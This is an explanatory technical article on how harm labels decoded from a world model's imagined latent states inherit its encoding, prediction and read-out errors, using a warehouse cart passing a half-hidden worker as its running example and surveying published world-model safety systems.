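# Harm labels decoded from a world model's own latent states, and how they inherit its errors

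## World models, decoding heads and harm reporters

A world model is a learned model that predicts future states or observations from past observations and a chosen action. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how these models work in driving and robotics: they take in current readings from cameras and other sensors, together with a condition such as an instruction, and predict the readings a short time later. Engineers use world models to plan a robot's movements, to train its control program on simulated experience, and to test that program before it controls a real robot. They can also make safety labels by reading from the predicted future whether somebody gets hurt, then train a second model on those labels.

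For example, a self-driving warehouse cart with one forward camera has to get past the end of a shelf, where a worker stands with half of their body hidden from the camera by the shelf. The cart's controller can choose among several action sequences, such as holding speed and passing close to the shelf, slowing down and swinging wide, or stopping. Each sequence has ten steps, and each step lasts a fifth of a second. The warehouse's operator has trained a world model on recordings from its carts, which contain thousands of uneventful passes, a few bumps against pallets, and no collisions with a person. Before the cart moves, the operator wants to know whether each sequence would harm the worker.

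### From a camera frame to a rollout

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, divides a world model into several functions, which may or may not be implemented in separate networks. The encoder turns an observation, usually with some of the preceding history, into a latent state, which is a compressed internal vector, or grid of vectors, that represents a moment of the scene. The latent state is much smaller than the observation. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 200 simulated control tasks, and its encoder turns a colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels, some 150,000 numbers, into a grid of 64 by 64. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use a single vector of 192 numbers.

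No single number in the cart's latent state is assigned to mean "worker, two metres ahead". If the state contains that information, it lies somewhere across the vector in whatever form training produced. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the internal state as a learned summary of the history, adequate for some questions and perhaps inadequate for others, and warns against equating it with the physical state.

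The dynamics model takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. Maes and colleagues train the encoder and dynamics model together on recorded frames and actions. The encoder maps two consecutive frames to latents, and the dynamics model predicts the second latent from the first and the action between them. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted latent and the encoder's latent for the second frame. With this loss alone, the encoder could make every prediction perfect by mapping all frames to the same vector, which would make the latents useless. The loss therefore includes another term that forces the latents to spread out.

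An image decoder, which turns a latent state back into a picture, is optional. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, train an encoder and decoder together to restore frames with random patches missing, and then train the dynamics model to predict the latents. Maes and colleagues train without a decoder and add one afterwards so that people can see what the latents contain. Their pictures of predicted futures preserve the layout of the scene but partly lose finer details, such as the angle of the robot's gripper.

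To look more than one step ahead, the world model takes its own predictions back in as input. Write E for the encoder, T for the dynamics model, o₀ for the current camera frame and a₀, a₁, a₂ for the first actions of a candidate sequence. Then:

z₀ = E(o₀),  ẑ₁ = T(z₀, a₀),  ẑ₂ = T(ẑ₁, a₁),  ẑ₃ = T(ẑ₂, a₂), and so on.

The series ẑ₁, ẑ₂, ẑ₃, … is a rollout. Many dynamics models draw a random sample at each step, so the same actions can give different rollouts. The cart's camera provides input only at the start, and T generates whatever happens to the worker in the rollout over the next two seconds.

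### Encoded and imagined latents

An encoded latent, such as z₀, is a latent state computed from a real observation. An imagined latent, marked by a hat over the z, is one that the world model predicts without a corresponding observation. Both have the same shape, so any network that accepts one will accept the other, and it is easy to confuse them. The reliability of a harm label depends almost entirely on which kind of latent it was decoded from.

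While a robot is running, the two kinds of latent alternate. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), the encoder receives the latest prediction and the new camera frame, and outputs a corrected latent. An encoded latent can thus retain information from an earlier prediction, which is useful if the worker disappears behind the shelf for a moment, but the new frame can correct it. During a rollout, the learned transition alone moves the state forward, as *Physical AI* points out, and its error accumulates with the length of the rollout because no new observations correct it.

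Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Mind the Gap*, using LeWorldModel in a simulated task where a robot has to push a block into place. They added a predictor that jumps several time steps at once, trained an image decoder on both encoded and imagined latents, and compared its pictures with the true future frames. The mean squared pixel error was 0.0040 from encoded latents and 0.0097 from imagined ones. Error also grew when the predictor reused its own output. On the second jump, the error in the predicted latent was 0.104 when the predictor started from the encoded latent of the frame in between, and 0.216 when it started from its own first prediction. These results come from one small model and only two jumps, so the exact ratios probably don't carry over to other settings. The pictures from imagined latents still looked right, with a structural similarity to the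 true frames of 0.98, where 1 means identical. Researchers call a rollout that looks plausible but departs from the real dynamics a hallucination.

### The two training stages

A decoding head is a small network that maps a latent state to a named quantity, such as which parts of the floor are occupied, a box around the worker, or whether the cart is touching anything. It can be very small if the latent state already encodes the information in a convenient form. Maes and colleagues trained their world model without giving it object positions, yet a linear map from its 192-number latent state recovered the block's position with a correlation of 0.99 with the truth. For the block's angle, the linear map reached a correlation of 0.90 and a small neural network reached 0.99.

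A harm reporter is a model trained to predict whether a proposed action would cause harm. For the cart, it takes the camera frame and one action sequence and computes a probability of harm in two stages.

To train the head, engineers collect recorded frames whose right answer is known from an annotator, a contact sensor or a simulator. They run the frames through the encoder and adjust the head until its output on each latent matches the known answer. The world model often stays frozen during this training, though some groups train the two together.

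**Training the reporter.** At this stage, nobody supplies answers. Engineers pick a starting frame and a candidate action sequence, roll the world model forward, and apply the trained head to every imagined latent. A fixed rule turns the head's outputs into a single decoded harm label, for instance "harmful" if the contact head's output exceeds 0.5 at any of the ten steps. The frame, action sequence and label together make one training example for the reporter. Because a rollout requires only computing time, engineers can generate millions of examples.

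The head is trained on encoded latents but applied to imagined ones. Engineers try to limit this mismatch by keeping rollouts short and starting them from recorded data. Because it has no simulator for some of its tasks, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) starts each rollout from a random five-step segment of recorded data and limits it to 16 imagined steps.

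The rollout and the head already produce a harm label, so the main reason to train a reporter is speed. The reporter needs only one pass and doesn't have to step through a prediction for every candidate. It can also accept inputs that the world model can't, such as an instruction in words.

The closest working relative of this scheme is the safety filter that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built for a robot arm. The arm had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them, a failure that anyone can see and hardly anyone could write down as a formula. They first trained a failure classifier ℓ on encoded latents of safe and unsafe frames, positive for safe and negative for failure. Then they trained a value function V on imagined rollouts. Leaving out averaging and a discount factor, V has to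 satisfy

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(ẑ′) },

where ẑ′ is the latent that the dynamics model predicts after action a. V is negative if the present state is a failure, or if every available action leads to one later. So ℓ does the work of the decoding head and V that of the reporter, although V answers a slightly different question: whether the robot can still avoid failure, whatever it does next.

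In a simulated driving task with a known correct answer, V separated safe from unsafe states nearly as accurately as a version with access to the true positions. The world model there had learned from 2,000 trajectories of random driving, which went through the obstacle as well as past it. The cart's recordings contain no trajectories like these. Nakamura and colleagues also state explicitly that even a perfectly solved V would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

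The same pattern appears outside safety. Hafner and colleagues trained a reward head on recorded play of the video game Minecraft, used it to annotate imagined rollouts, and trained a value head on the annotations. Their agent was the first to obtain diamonds without any practice in the game itself, a task that takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Dream to Remember* (2026) trains a success classifier on encoded latents from demonstrations and uses it to score every step of imagined rollouts, to improve a robot's control program. It drops the learned reward for another, less accurate world model, on the grounds that the model is not good enough to optimise a control program inside it.

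### Why anyone wants labels from an imagined future

The best labels would be measurements of what happened when a cart took the action, recorded by sensors or by a conventional simulator that holds the full state. It would be unacceptable to drive carts into workers to collect them. An agent that learns only from its own experience has to drive off a cliff to learn that it should avoid one, as Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) observe in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Waiting for accidents to happen would yield few examples, and people would be hurt.

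A conventional physics simulator avoids this problem because it stores the position of every object and computes contacts explicitly, so it can look up each label. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) gets its failure labels from simulators in this way. But somebody has to build the warehouse in the simulator first, and the outcomes are only as accurate as the simulator's models of friction, materials and motors (and, for the cart, of how workers move). A learned world model learns from footage what the actual warehouse looks like and what usually happens there, but it has no stored list of true positions and contacts. To find out whether the cart in a rollout touches the worker, someone has to watch the decoded video, or a head has to read the answer from the latents.

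A decoding head that labels harm takes over work that earlier methods gave to people. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) generated hypothetical behaviour with a learned model, had simulated users label it good, unsafe or neutral, and trained a reward model on the labels. In a simple navigation task, the reward model classified every unsafe state correctly. Rahtz and colleagues applied the method to a three-dimensional game with real people, who spent 160 hours exploring carefully to provide footage and 10 hours judging imagined clips. In the version where the agent could fall off the edge of the arena, training involved between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe incidents than standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. When the researchers removed every unsafe trajectory from the footage, the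 agent's safety in use did not change significantly. That is encouraging for a company whose recordings contain no accidents, though a visible open edge is a very simple hazard.

The head still needs examples of harm. *SafeDojo* (2026), a system that trains robot arms inside a video world model, includes a head that predicts contact from the current latents and the proposed actions. That head learned from 1,500 simulated trajectories per task family, half of them with collisions. To adapt to a real arm, SafeDojo used 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe robot data. Similarly, anything the cart's head or world model learns about hitting a person must come from outside the company's own footage.

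Wang and colleagues describe how this can go wrong when a robot approaches an obstacle that it can't fully see. The obstacle drops out of the internal state, so the rollout shows a clear path and the planner takes it. If the obstacle were the half-hidden worker, even a head that worked perfectly would find no contact in the rollout and label the sequence harmless. When a harm reporter learns from such labels, to what extent do its verdicts describe what would happen in the warehouse, and to what extent only what the world model predicts? Which checks could reveal the difference without being most likely to fail where the world model is wrong?

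## Where occupancy, box and contact labels come from

The meaning of a decoded harm label depends on how engineers trained the head that produces it. The two most important choices are whether to train the head on encoded or imagined latents, and whether to take its training targets from measured outcomes or from the world model's own output.

Engineers could train the cart's contact head on encoded recorded frames, using as the target whether the cart's bumper switch had closed at that moment. They could also roll the world model forward from a recorded frame and train the head on the imagined latents. The target could still come from the bumper switch, which recorded what happened over the same two seconds. It could instead describe the rollout itself. For example, someone could watch the decoded video and mark the step at which the cart touches something.

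Published systems use most of these combinations. *Frozen Forecasting* (Walker, Vélez and colleagues, 2025) trains heads on recorded video and applies them to forecasts, and *LO-World* (Liao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does the same for occupancy. *Move, Don't Think* (Kohlbrenner, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) uses imagined latents and measured contacts to train a contact head for a robot that dodges balls. *DreamTraj* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains a head partly on generated video, with the motion in that video as the target. *OmniNWM* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rule to generated occupancy. The safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues has two learned parts, which get separate rows in the table. Annotations of recorded frames count as measured because they describe what happened.

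| System | Quantity | Trains on | Source of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues | Pixels, depth, point tracks, boxes | Encoded latents | Measured: recorded, annotated video |
| Liao and colleagues | Occupancy | Encoded latents | Measured: annotated driving scenes |
| Kohlbrenner and colleagues | First contact | Imagined latents | Measured: the simulator's contact flag |
| Ding and colleagues, generated clips | Object motion | Imagined latents | Own output: motion in the generated video |
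| Li and colleagues | Occupancy, then a rule | Images, depth and class maps | Measured: annotated occupancy |
| Nakamura and colleagues, classifier | Present failure | Encoded latents | Measured: simulator state or hand labels |
| Nakamura and colleagues, value function | Unavoidable failure | Imagined latents | Own output: the classifier's readings of rollouts |

### Heads trained on recorded frames

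The simplest arrangement is to train a head on recorded frames and then apply it to forecasts without adjustment. Walker and colleagues measured how much worse heads perform when used this way. They froze nine pretrained vision models as encoders and trained heads on each for four tasks: restoring a frame's pixels, estimating depth, tracking points, and placing boxes around objects in Waymo's driving videos. A separate network learned to generate the latents of the next 12 frames from those of 4 observed frames. In the Waymo videos, 12 frames cover 2.4 seconds, about as long as the cart's action sequences. This network takes no action as input, so it is a video forecaster and not quite a world model, but its heads are likewise trained on encoded latents and applied to imagined ones.

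Boxes are scored by intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. With the best encoder for this task, the head scored 0.77 on the latents of real frames and 0.56 on forecast latents, averaged over ten random forecasts per clip. If the whole error were a sideways shift, a score of 0.77 would mean the box was off by 13% of its width, and 0.56 would mean 28%. For a worker half a metre wide, those shifts are 6 and 14 centimetres, and the difference could decide whether a close pass counts as a collision. The average box score fell for all nine encoders. The other tasks also got worse. With the encoder that scored best on boxes, the average depth error rose from 9% to 19%, and the point-tracking score fell from 0.83 to 0.58.

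Several things contribute to this drop, and the experiment doesn't separate them. A car at a junction may turn or go straight, so a sensible forecast can still be wrong. The forecaster also makes mistakes about things that the observed frames do determine. The head may also decode forecast latents poorly because it never trained on any. Halving or doubling the width of the head made little difference to forecasts of pixels and depth, so a bigger head probably wouldn't help much.

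The best of the ten forecasts reached an overlap of 0.66, which suggests that uncertainty about the future explains a good part of the drop. But nobody can pick the best forecast without knowing the true boxes, so anyone labeling rollouts has to work with an average forecast.

Drawing ten forecasts is still worthwhile. When Walker and colleagues trained a network to output a single forecast instead, its average overlap was slightly higher, at 0.58, but its box trajectories as a group resembled the real ones less. A network that outputs one forecast tends towards the middle of the possible futures. If the half-hidden worker might either stay put or step out in front of the cart, the middle forecast is a half-step that the worker would probably never take, and it might show the cart missing the worker. With ten forecasts, engineers can label the sequence harmful if any of them contains a contact.

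A head's accuracy on recorded frames is also a poor guide for choosing between good encoders. In three of the four tasks, the encoder that did best on recorded frames was not the best on forecasts. For point tracking, the best encoder on recorded frames scored 0.83 on those frames and 0.58 on forecasts, while an encoder taken from a video generator scored 0.76 and 0.64. The cart's operator could therefore find that a contact head is excellent on recorded frames and still learn little about the labels it will produce from forecasts.

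Occupancy labels become less accurate the further ahead the world model forecasts. The world model of Liao and colleagues divides the space around a car into cells 0.4 metres wide, each either free or filled by a known class of object, such as a car or a pedestrian. It encodes these grids together with laser scans, then forecasts three seconds of latents from two seconds of history and the car's planned path. The decoder learned to reproduce recorded occupancy from encoded latents. On forecast latents, the overlap between predicted and recorded filled cells was 61.8% after one second and 53.3% after three. When the class of each cell also had to be right, the overlap, averaged over classes, was 53.4% after one second, 39.4% after three and 27.5% after six. So the forecasts preserve an object's location better than its class, which matters if the harm rule treats a worker differently from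 a pallet.

Another version of the same model also receives map layouts and boxes around the other road users in the future frames. Its class-sensitive overlap after six seconds was 43.5%. That version is useful for generating training scenes, but its score doesn't apply to the cart, because the worker's future position isn't known in advance.

### Contact heads trained on rollouts

If a head misreads imagined latents because its training included none, the obvious remedy is to add them. Kohlbrenner and colleagues did this in a simulation where a humanoid robot has to dodge balls thrown from two or three metres away. Each of the 64 distance sensors across the robot's body produces a depth image of 8 by 8 pixels, and the encoder compresses these images into 512 numbers. The dynamics model uses the last three latents and the robot's current action to predict the next nine latents, a tenth of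 a second apart. It predicts all nine at once, unlike the cart's world model, which predicts one step at a time.

The researchers trained and froze the encoder, then trained and froze the dynamics model. Next they ran the dynamics model from moments in the recordings, stored the rollouts, and trained the contact head on them. The contact labels came from a simulator flag that records whether a ball is touching the robot. Each training example pairs the rollout from a given moment with the simulator's flag over the nine steps that followed that moment in the recording.

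The recordings contained plenty of contacts to learn from. Half of the 6,000 trajectories came from robots that had only partly learned to dodge, and about one in eight steps in the validation data involved contact. On a real cart, a touch sensor could supply the contact flag, but only for the few times the cart bumped into a pallet.

For each future step r, the head outputs a hazard hᵣ, which is the probability that the first contact happens at step r if there has been none before. The probability it assigns to a first contact at step k is then

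P(first contact at k) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₖ₋₁) hₖ.

Training raises this probability for the step at which the simulator recorded the first contact. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum of penalties, with −log hₖ for the contact step k and −log(1 − hₜ) for each earlier step t. The loss excludes steps after the contact, and a window without contact contributes only penalties of the second kind. Kohlbrenner and colleagues average the two kinds separately so that the many uneventful steps don't outweigh the single contact step. They also add a smaller penalty for ranking an earlier step above the contact step. To score step r, the head receives the generated latents only up to step r − 1. In use, the first step with a hazard of at least 0.5 counts as the contact.

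If the dynamics model tends to place the ball a little too far from the robot just before impact, a head trained on encoded latents would classify many of those rollouts as near misses. Kohlbrenner and colleagues train their head on the same rollouts with the contact flag set, so it can learn that a ball that appears that close usually hits. They chose to train on stored rollouts so that the head could use measured outcomes to correct for the dynamics model's errors.

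The head can only correct errors that recur and leave a trace in the latents. If a ball starts outside the sensors' range and never appears in the rollout, a hit and a miss produce the same latents. At best, the head can then output how often robots got hit after an empty rollout. It also learned its corrections from balls of one size, thrown at four to six metres per second, so those corrections may not hold for other objects or speeds.

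The dynamics model receives only the robot's current action and holds it for all nine steps, whereas the recorded robot chose a new action 60 times a second. The contact flag therefore records what happened while the robot kept dodging, not what would have happened if it had held that one action. A harm reporter trained on these labels would estimate the risk of an action followed by the robot's usual behaviour. To get labels for fixed ten-step sequences, the cart's engineers would have to pair each rollout with a recording in which the cart took the same ten actions.

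The head classified 96.9% of contact steps and 83.8% of the others correctly. Because contacts are much rarer, it raised 19,597 false alarms and made 16,737 correct detections, so fewer than half of its contact predictions were right. Its overall accuracy was 85.5%, lower than the 87.5% that a head would get by never predicting contact. Such a head would miss every collision, so overall accuracy is a bad measure here. For safety, false alarms are better than missed contacts, but a reporter trained on these labels would reject many harmless actions. Kohlbrenner and colleagues report no comparison with a head trained on encoded latents, so it's unclear how much the pairing helped.

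The researchers built the head to test whether forecasting contact helps a robot learn to dodge, and found that it didn't. Robots that received only the nearest distance from each sensor reached a 10% success rate after 770 rounds of training. Robots that also received the predicted distances and time of contact needed 1,738 rounds. Even adding the ball's true position at impact to its current position slowed learning. These results concern how quickly a small control network learns with extra inputs, so they are not evidence against using contact forecasts as labels.

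Ding and colleagues built a system that takes one image and an instruction, such as to tip a kettle and pour, and predicts how the object will move. It runs a frozen video generator through 16 of its 40 steps and reads the motion from the generator's internal features. For recorded training clips, the targets are the object's measured positions and orientations. For generated clips, the researchers let the generator finish the video and recovered the motion with tracking software. People then screened the results and kept 2,063 of 7,815 videos.

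The recorded motion is never the target for a generated clip, even though both start from the same frame and instruction. Ding and colleagues explain that the generator produces a plausible motion, which may not be the one that happened. On 414 held-out generated clips, the median position error over two seconds was 3 centimetres. This figure measures agreement with the generated videos, so it would be just as low if real kettles moved differently.

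In the dodgeball task, this scheme would label a rollout "no contact" if the ball misses in the rollout, even if it hit the robot in the simulator. That label correctly describes the rollout, but the measured contact is better for protecting workers, if recordings of the same actions exist.

### Scores computed by rule from generated occupancy

A contact head needs examples of contact. If the world model can generate a map of occupied space, a simple geometric rule can check whether the vehicle overlaps with anything without needing such examples. Li and colleagues built a driving system on this idea. Their world model generates video for the six cameras around a car, along with depth and a class for each pixel. Another learned network combines these into a three-dimensional grid whose cells carry classes such as "car", "barrier" or "drivable surface". The system reads occupancy from decoded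 images and depth, not directly from the latents.

A trajectory then gets the score

R = 1 + (R_col + R_bd + R_vel) / N,

where N is a normalising constant and v is the car's speed. The three terms are penalties:

- R_col = −0.5 |v| if the space the car takes up overlaps with an obstacle.
- R_bd = −0.3 if the car leaves the drivable surface.
- R_vel = −0.2 tanh(|v − v_target|) for driving faster or slower than the target speed. The function tanh levels off at 1, so this penalty never exceeds 0.2.

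These weights reflect a judgement about harm. If speed is in metres per second, a collision below 0.6 metres per second is penalised less than leaving the drivable surface, and the formula doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from a barrier. A cart that slowly pinned a worker against a shelf would get a mild penalty. Li and colleagues tried several sets of weights with their own driving planner in 150 scenes. With a collision weight of 0.8, the planner collided in 2.1% of scenes but often froze in traffic, and it passed only 74.6% of them. With a speed weight of 0.6, it collided in 14.5%. With the weights they chose, it collided in 3.4% and passed 87.3%.

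The planner drives in the generated world, and the generated occupancy determines its score. Li and colleagues call this loop reliable for several reasons. Earlier systems scored generated video with a separate image-based model, which can fail on images unlike its training data. Li and colleagues instead use a fixed rule, which has no training data. Their world model also generates colour, depth and classes together from a shared latent, so the occupancy should match the picture. To address the concern that the system evaluates itself, they computed the same scores from annotated occupancy, and again from laser scans and annotated boxes. The scores from generated occupancy correlated with these at 0.96 and 0.94, respectively.

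The high correlations are only limited evidence that the collision penalties are accurate. The speed penalty doesn't depend on occupancy, so it is identical in both sets of scores and raises the correlation even when the occupancy is poor. Collisions are rare in recorded driving, so the collision penalty contributes little. A grid that missed many pedestrians could still produce scores that correlate well.

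The system's accuracy by class suggests that this concern is real. Overlap with the annotated occupancy was 53.1% for drivable surface but only 11.8% for pedestrians. The average over all classes was 19.8%, higher than for any camera-based or laser-based method in the comparison. A small object loses most of its overlap if the grid places it one or two cells off, so the low figure doesn't mean that most pedestrians are missing, but the collision rule depends on exactly those cells.

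Recordings also contain only the drives that took place, so they can't show how other people would have reacted to a different one. In one generated scene, the car cuts in front of a truck and the truck yields. Li and colleagues present this as a strength. They argue that recorded driving by experts is close to an equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour, and that yielding is the most likely response to a cut-in. They may well be right, but the score for an aggressive manoeuvre then depends on the other driver reacting well. A real truck driver who is looking at a phone won't slow down, but a rule that checks the rollout for overlaps will find none, because the generated truck yielded.

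### Safety values learned in imagination

In the safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues, the classifier ℓ corresponds to the decoding head and the value function V to the reporter. The labels for ℓ all describe measured outcomes. In simulation, they came from the simulator's stored state. In one task, for example, a block counted as fallen once it had tilted far enough towards the table. For the arm that lifts a bag of sweets, the lead author went through 1,300 recorded trajectories, including 150 deliberate spills, and marked the frame where each failure began. This took about two and a half hours.

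In the driving task, each rollout used to train V starts from a random recorded frame and lasts at most 25 steps, to limit drift. The full version of V's equation, with averaging and a discount factor γ, is the safety Bellman equation:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min { ℓ(z), max over actions a of E[V(ẑ′)] },

where ẑ′ is again the predicted next latent, and E is the average over the dynamics model's random predictions. In words, a moment is as safe as the lower of two numbers: the classifier's rating of the moment itself, and the average safety of the next moment if the robot takes its best action. The discount factor is 0.9999, so the first term hardly matters. It is there to make repeated updates converge on a single answer. The equation comes from control theory, where z is the true physical state, engineers write ℓ by hand, and the dynamics are known. Nakamura and colleagues put learned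 parts in place of all three.

To compare V with a harm reporter, it helps to leave out the discount and the randomness and apply the equation repeatedly. The result is

V(z₀) = max over action sequences of { min over steps k of ℓ(ẑₖ) }.

For a fixed action sequence, the part in curly brackets is an ordinary decoded harm label, which marks the sequence as harmful if its lowest rating is negative. V adds only the search for the best sequence.

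To check a proposed action, the filter runs the dynamics model one step with that action and computes V at the predicted latent. If V is at or below a threshold, which was 0.3 for the real arm, the filter replaces the action with one from its own safety policy. In the driving task, the researchers trained the network to score each action directly, so the filter didn't need the prediction step. In both cases, the filter takes an observation and a proposed action and predicts whether harm will follow. V is a harm reporter trained on decoded labels, because every training target comes from ℓ's ratings of rollouts and V's own estimates one step later, and training uses no measured outcome after the starting frame.

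V can also give a warning before any failure is visible. In one recording of a simulated task, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones, and the red blocks fell over. V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected failure only at step 28, when they were down.

V is more lenient than a label for a fixed plan because it is based on the best sequence the search finds. If a cart is heading straight for a worker two metres away but can still brake, V is positive even if the planned sequence never brakes. This suits a filter that checks every action and can intervene later, but it would be the wrong label for an operator who approves all ten steps in advance.

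Averaging over random predictions can also hide a danger. If the worker stays behind the shelf in nine rollouts out of ten (V = 0.5) but steps out and is hit by the cart in the tenth (V = −1), the average is 0.35. This is above the arm's threshold, so the filter would let the action through. Nakamura and colleagues point out that designers could use the worst of several samples instead, which would make the filter more cautious.

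In the driving task, V wrongly rated 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. For the version with access to the true positions, these figures were 1.1% and 0.8%, so the version that worked from images was more cautious. The researchers then trained the world model on data in which the car only went straight or turned left. This led to false alarms, with V rating states as unsafe if the car would have had to turn right to avoid the obstacle. If the training data lacked a hazard, the filter would instead miss it, because the filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict. For that reason, Nakamura and colleagues say that the training data must include some unsafe examples.

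A test with other sweets shows how V can fail while the encoder still works. The arm's filter had trained only on red bags of Skittles. When the researchers replayed a recorded motion known to cause a spill, the filter also prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and whose sweets differ in weight, although for one kind it began to intervene before the spill, but too late. The researchers suspect that the encoder maps all the bags to similar latents, while the dynamics model has only learned how a Skittles bag behaves. If they are right, the rollouts predicted that the M&M's bags would behave like Skittles bags, and V learned from rollouts of the same kind. Some later filters compare the predictions of an ensemble of dynamics models to catch unfamiliar cases.

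## What a decoded label describes: the imagined future or the physical one

A decoded harm label can seem to show both whether this rollout contains a collision and whether the physical cart would hit the worker if it carried out the same actions. Engineers can investigate the rollout on the computer, but they need measured outcomes to determine what would happen in the warehouse. A label can be right about the rollout and wrong about the warehouse, or the reverse, and the repair depends on which error occurred.

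### Three kinds of error

Suppose the cart carries out the first k actions and its camera then records the frame oₖ. The encoder turns this frame into the encoded latent zₖ = E(oₖ). The world model has already predicted an imagined latent ẑₖ for the same moment, and the contact head D has produced a reading D(ẑₖ) from it.

Encoding loss is information about the scene that the encoder discards, so no head can recover it from the latent. In the extreme case, a frame o with a worker in the cart's path and a frame o′ without one get the same latent. Then D(E(o)) = D(E(o′)) for every head D, and every head is wrong about one of the two frames.

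Prediction error is the difference between the imagined future and what would physically follow. Engineers usually measure it as the distance between the latents ẑₖ and zₖ, as *When World Models Lie* does while a robot is running. This measurement misses whatever the encoder discards. If the encoder discards information about workers, then even when the cart hits one, both latents represent an empty aisle and match.

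Read-out error is the difference between what the head outputs and what the rollout contains. For example, the worker and the cart overlap in the imagined latent, but the head's output for contact stays below 0.5.

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) defines a latent world model as faithful if it has neither of the first two errors. Different physical states must get different latents, and predicting an action's effect from a latent must give the same result as carrying out the action and encoding the outcome. A model can meet the second condition and badly fail the first, for example when its encoder maps every frame to the same vector.

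Read-out error makes a label wrong about the rollout, and usually about the warehouse too. Prediction error makes it wrong only about the warehouse. Encoding loss does the same, but it can also leave nothing in the rollout for the label to be right or wrong about. If the latent doesn't represent a pan's temperature, for example, the pan in the rollout is neither overheated nor cool, whatever number a temperature head outputs.

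### The worker at the end of the shelf

Suppose the cart holds its speed and passes close to the shelf. In the first three cases below, it would hit the worker.

| Case | Rollout | Label | Right about the rollout? | Right about the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker fades from the rollout | Empty aisle | Harmless | Yes | No |
| The head misses a collision | Collision | Harmless | No | No |
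| Two errors cancel | Near miss | Harmful | No | Yes |
| The worker might step either way | No collision | Harmless | Yes | Neither true nor false |

When the worker fades from the rollout, the head correctly decodes the rollout as empty space, and a more accurate head would produce the same label. When the rollout contains a collision but the head misses it, a more accurate head would fix the label. In both cases the label is "harmless" and the cart hits the worker, so comparing labels with measured outcomes can't show whether the rollout or the head was wrong.

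In the third case, the dynamics model places the worker slightly too far away, and the head tends to report contact slightly too early. The two errors cancel, so the label is right by luck. Kohlbrenner and colleagues produce such cancellations on purpose by training their head on rollouts labelled with the simulator's contact flag. If engineers later improve the dynamics model but keep the old head, the head will raise false alarms on real near misses.

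### When the worker might step either way

The last case involves no error. Suppose that, in situations that look like this one to the cart's camera, the worker steps out and gets hit 30% of the time. A perfect world model would then generate a collision in 30% of its rollouts. The other 70% would get the label "harmless", and each would be a fair sample of what could happen.

Given what the camera shows, the action has a probability of harm, p, but the label has only two values, so a single label can't be true or false of the action. Engineers can compare p with q, the frequency of harm across many rollouts. In *PAWBench*, Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) require that repeated rollouts of a world model from the same observation and action produce outcomes with the same probabilities as the real ones.

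Comparing labels with real outcomes one at a time gives a misleading result. If one rollout and one real pass are independent draws, they disagree with probability

q(1 − p) + p(1 − q) = p + q(1 − 2p).

When the probability of a collision is p = 0.3, the perfect model disagrees with the real outcome 42% of the time, while a model that never generates a collision disagrees only 30% of the time. A model that leaves out harm will score better on this comparison whenever harm is less likely than not.

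The Brier score avoids this. It is (q − y)², where y is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if not, and lower is better. Its expected value is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q = p. In the example, the perfect model scores 0.21 and the model without collisions scores 0.30. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) recommends scores of this type for video generators. It also points out that a generator may be able to show a rare event on request without giving it a reliable probability. A requested collision could help train the cart's contact head, but it contains no information about how often collisions happen.

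Estimating q takes many rollouts when harm is rare. If the world model generates a collision in 1% of rollouts, there is about a 60% chance that 50 rollouts will contain none. It takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Extra rollouts make the estimate of q more precise, but they don't bring q closer to p.

Current video generators often get such frequencies wrong. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on nine scenes with known probabilities. Each generator made 32 videos of each scene, all continuing the same picture. In one scene, which is close to the cart's problem, a person walks up to a symmetrical T-junction and should turn left in half of the videos. For most combinations of scene and generator, the frequencies differed significantly from the correct ones, although 32 videos are only enough to detect large differences. In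 Veo 3.1's videos of a die roll, the die landed on the same number every time.

Pu and colleagues generated 50 rollouts per scene with eleven systems. They measured the distance between generated and true probabilities on a scale where a 70/30 split for a fair coin scores 20. The best system averaged 20.5 and the worst 43.1. Increasing the rollouts to 100 produced more of the possible outcomes but hardly changed these distances. Both Pu's and Sadeghi's teams tested general video generators that follow a written prompt, mostly on things like dice and coins, so the figures don't transfer to a warehouse model. The results do show that a system can generate futures that are each plausible and still get the odds badly wrong.

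Pu and colleagues also count rollouts with an unreadable outcome separately, and a harm labeler should do the same. If the worker becomes a blur halfway through, a rule that checks for contact will detect none, and counting the rollout as harmless would lower q.

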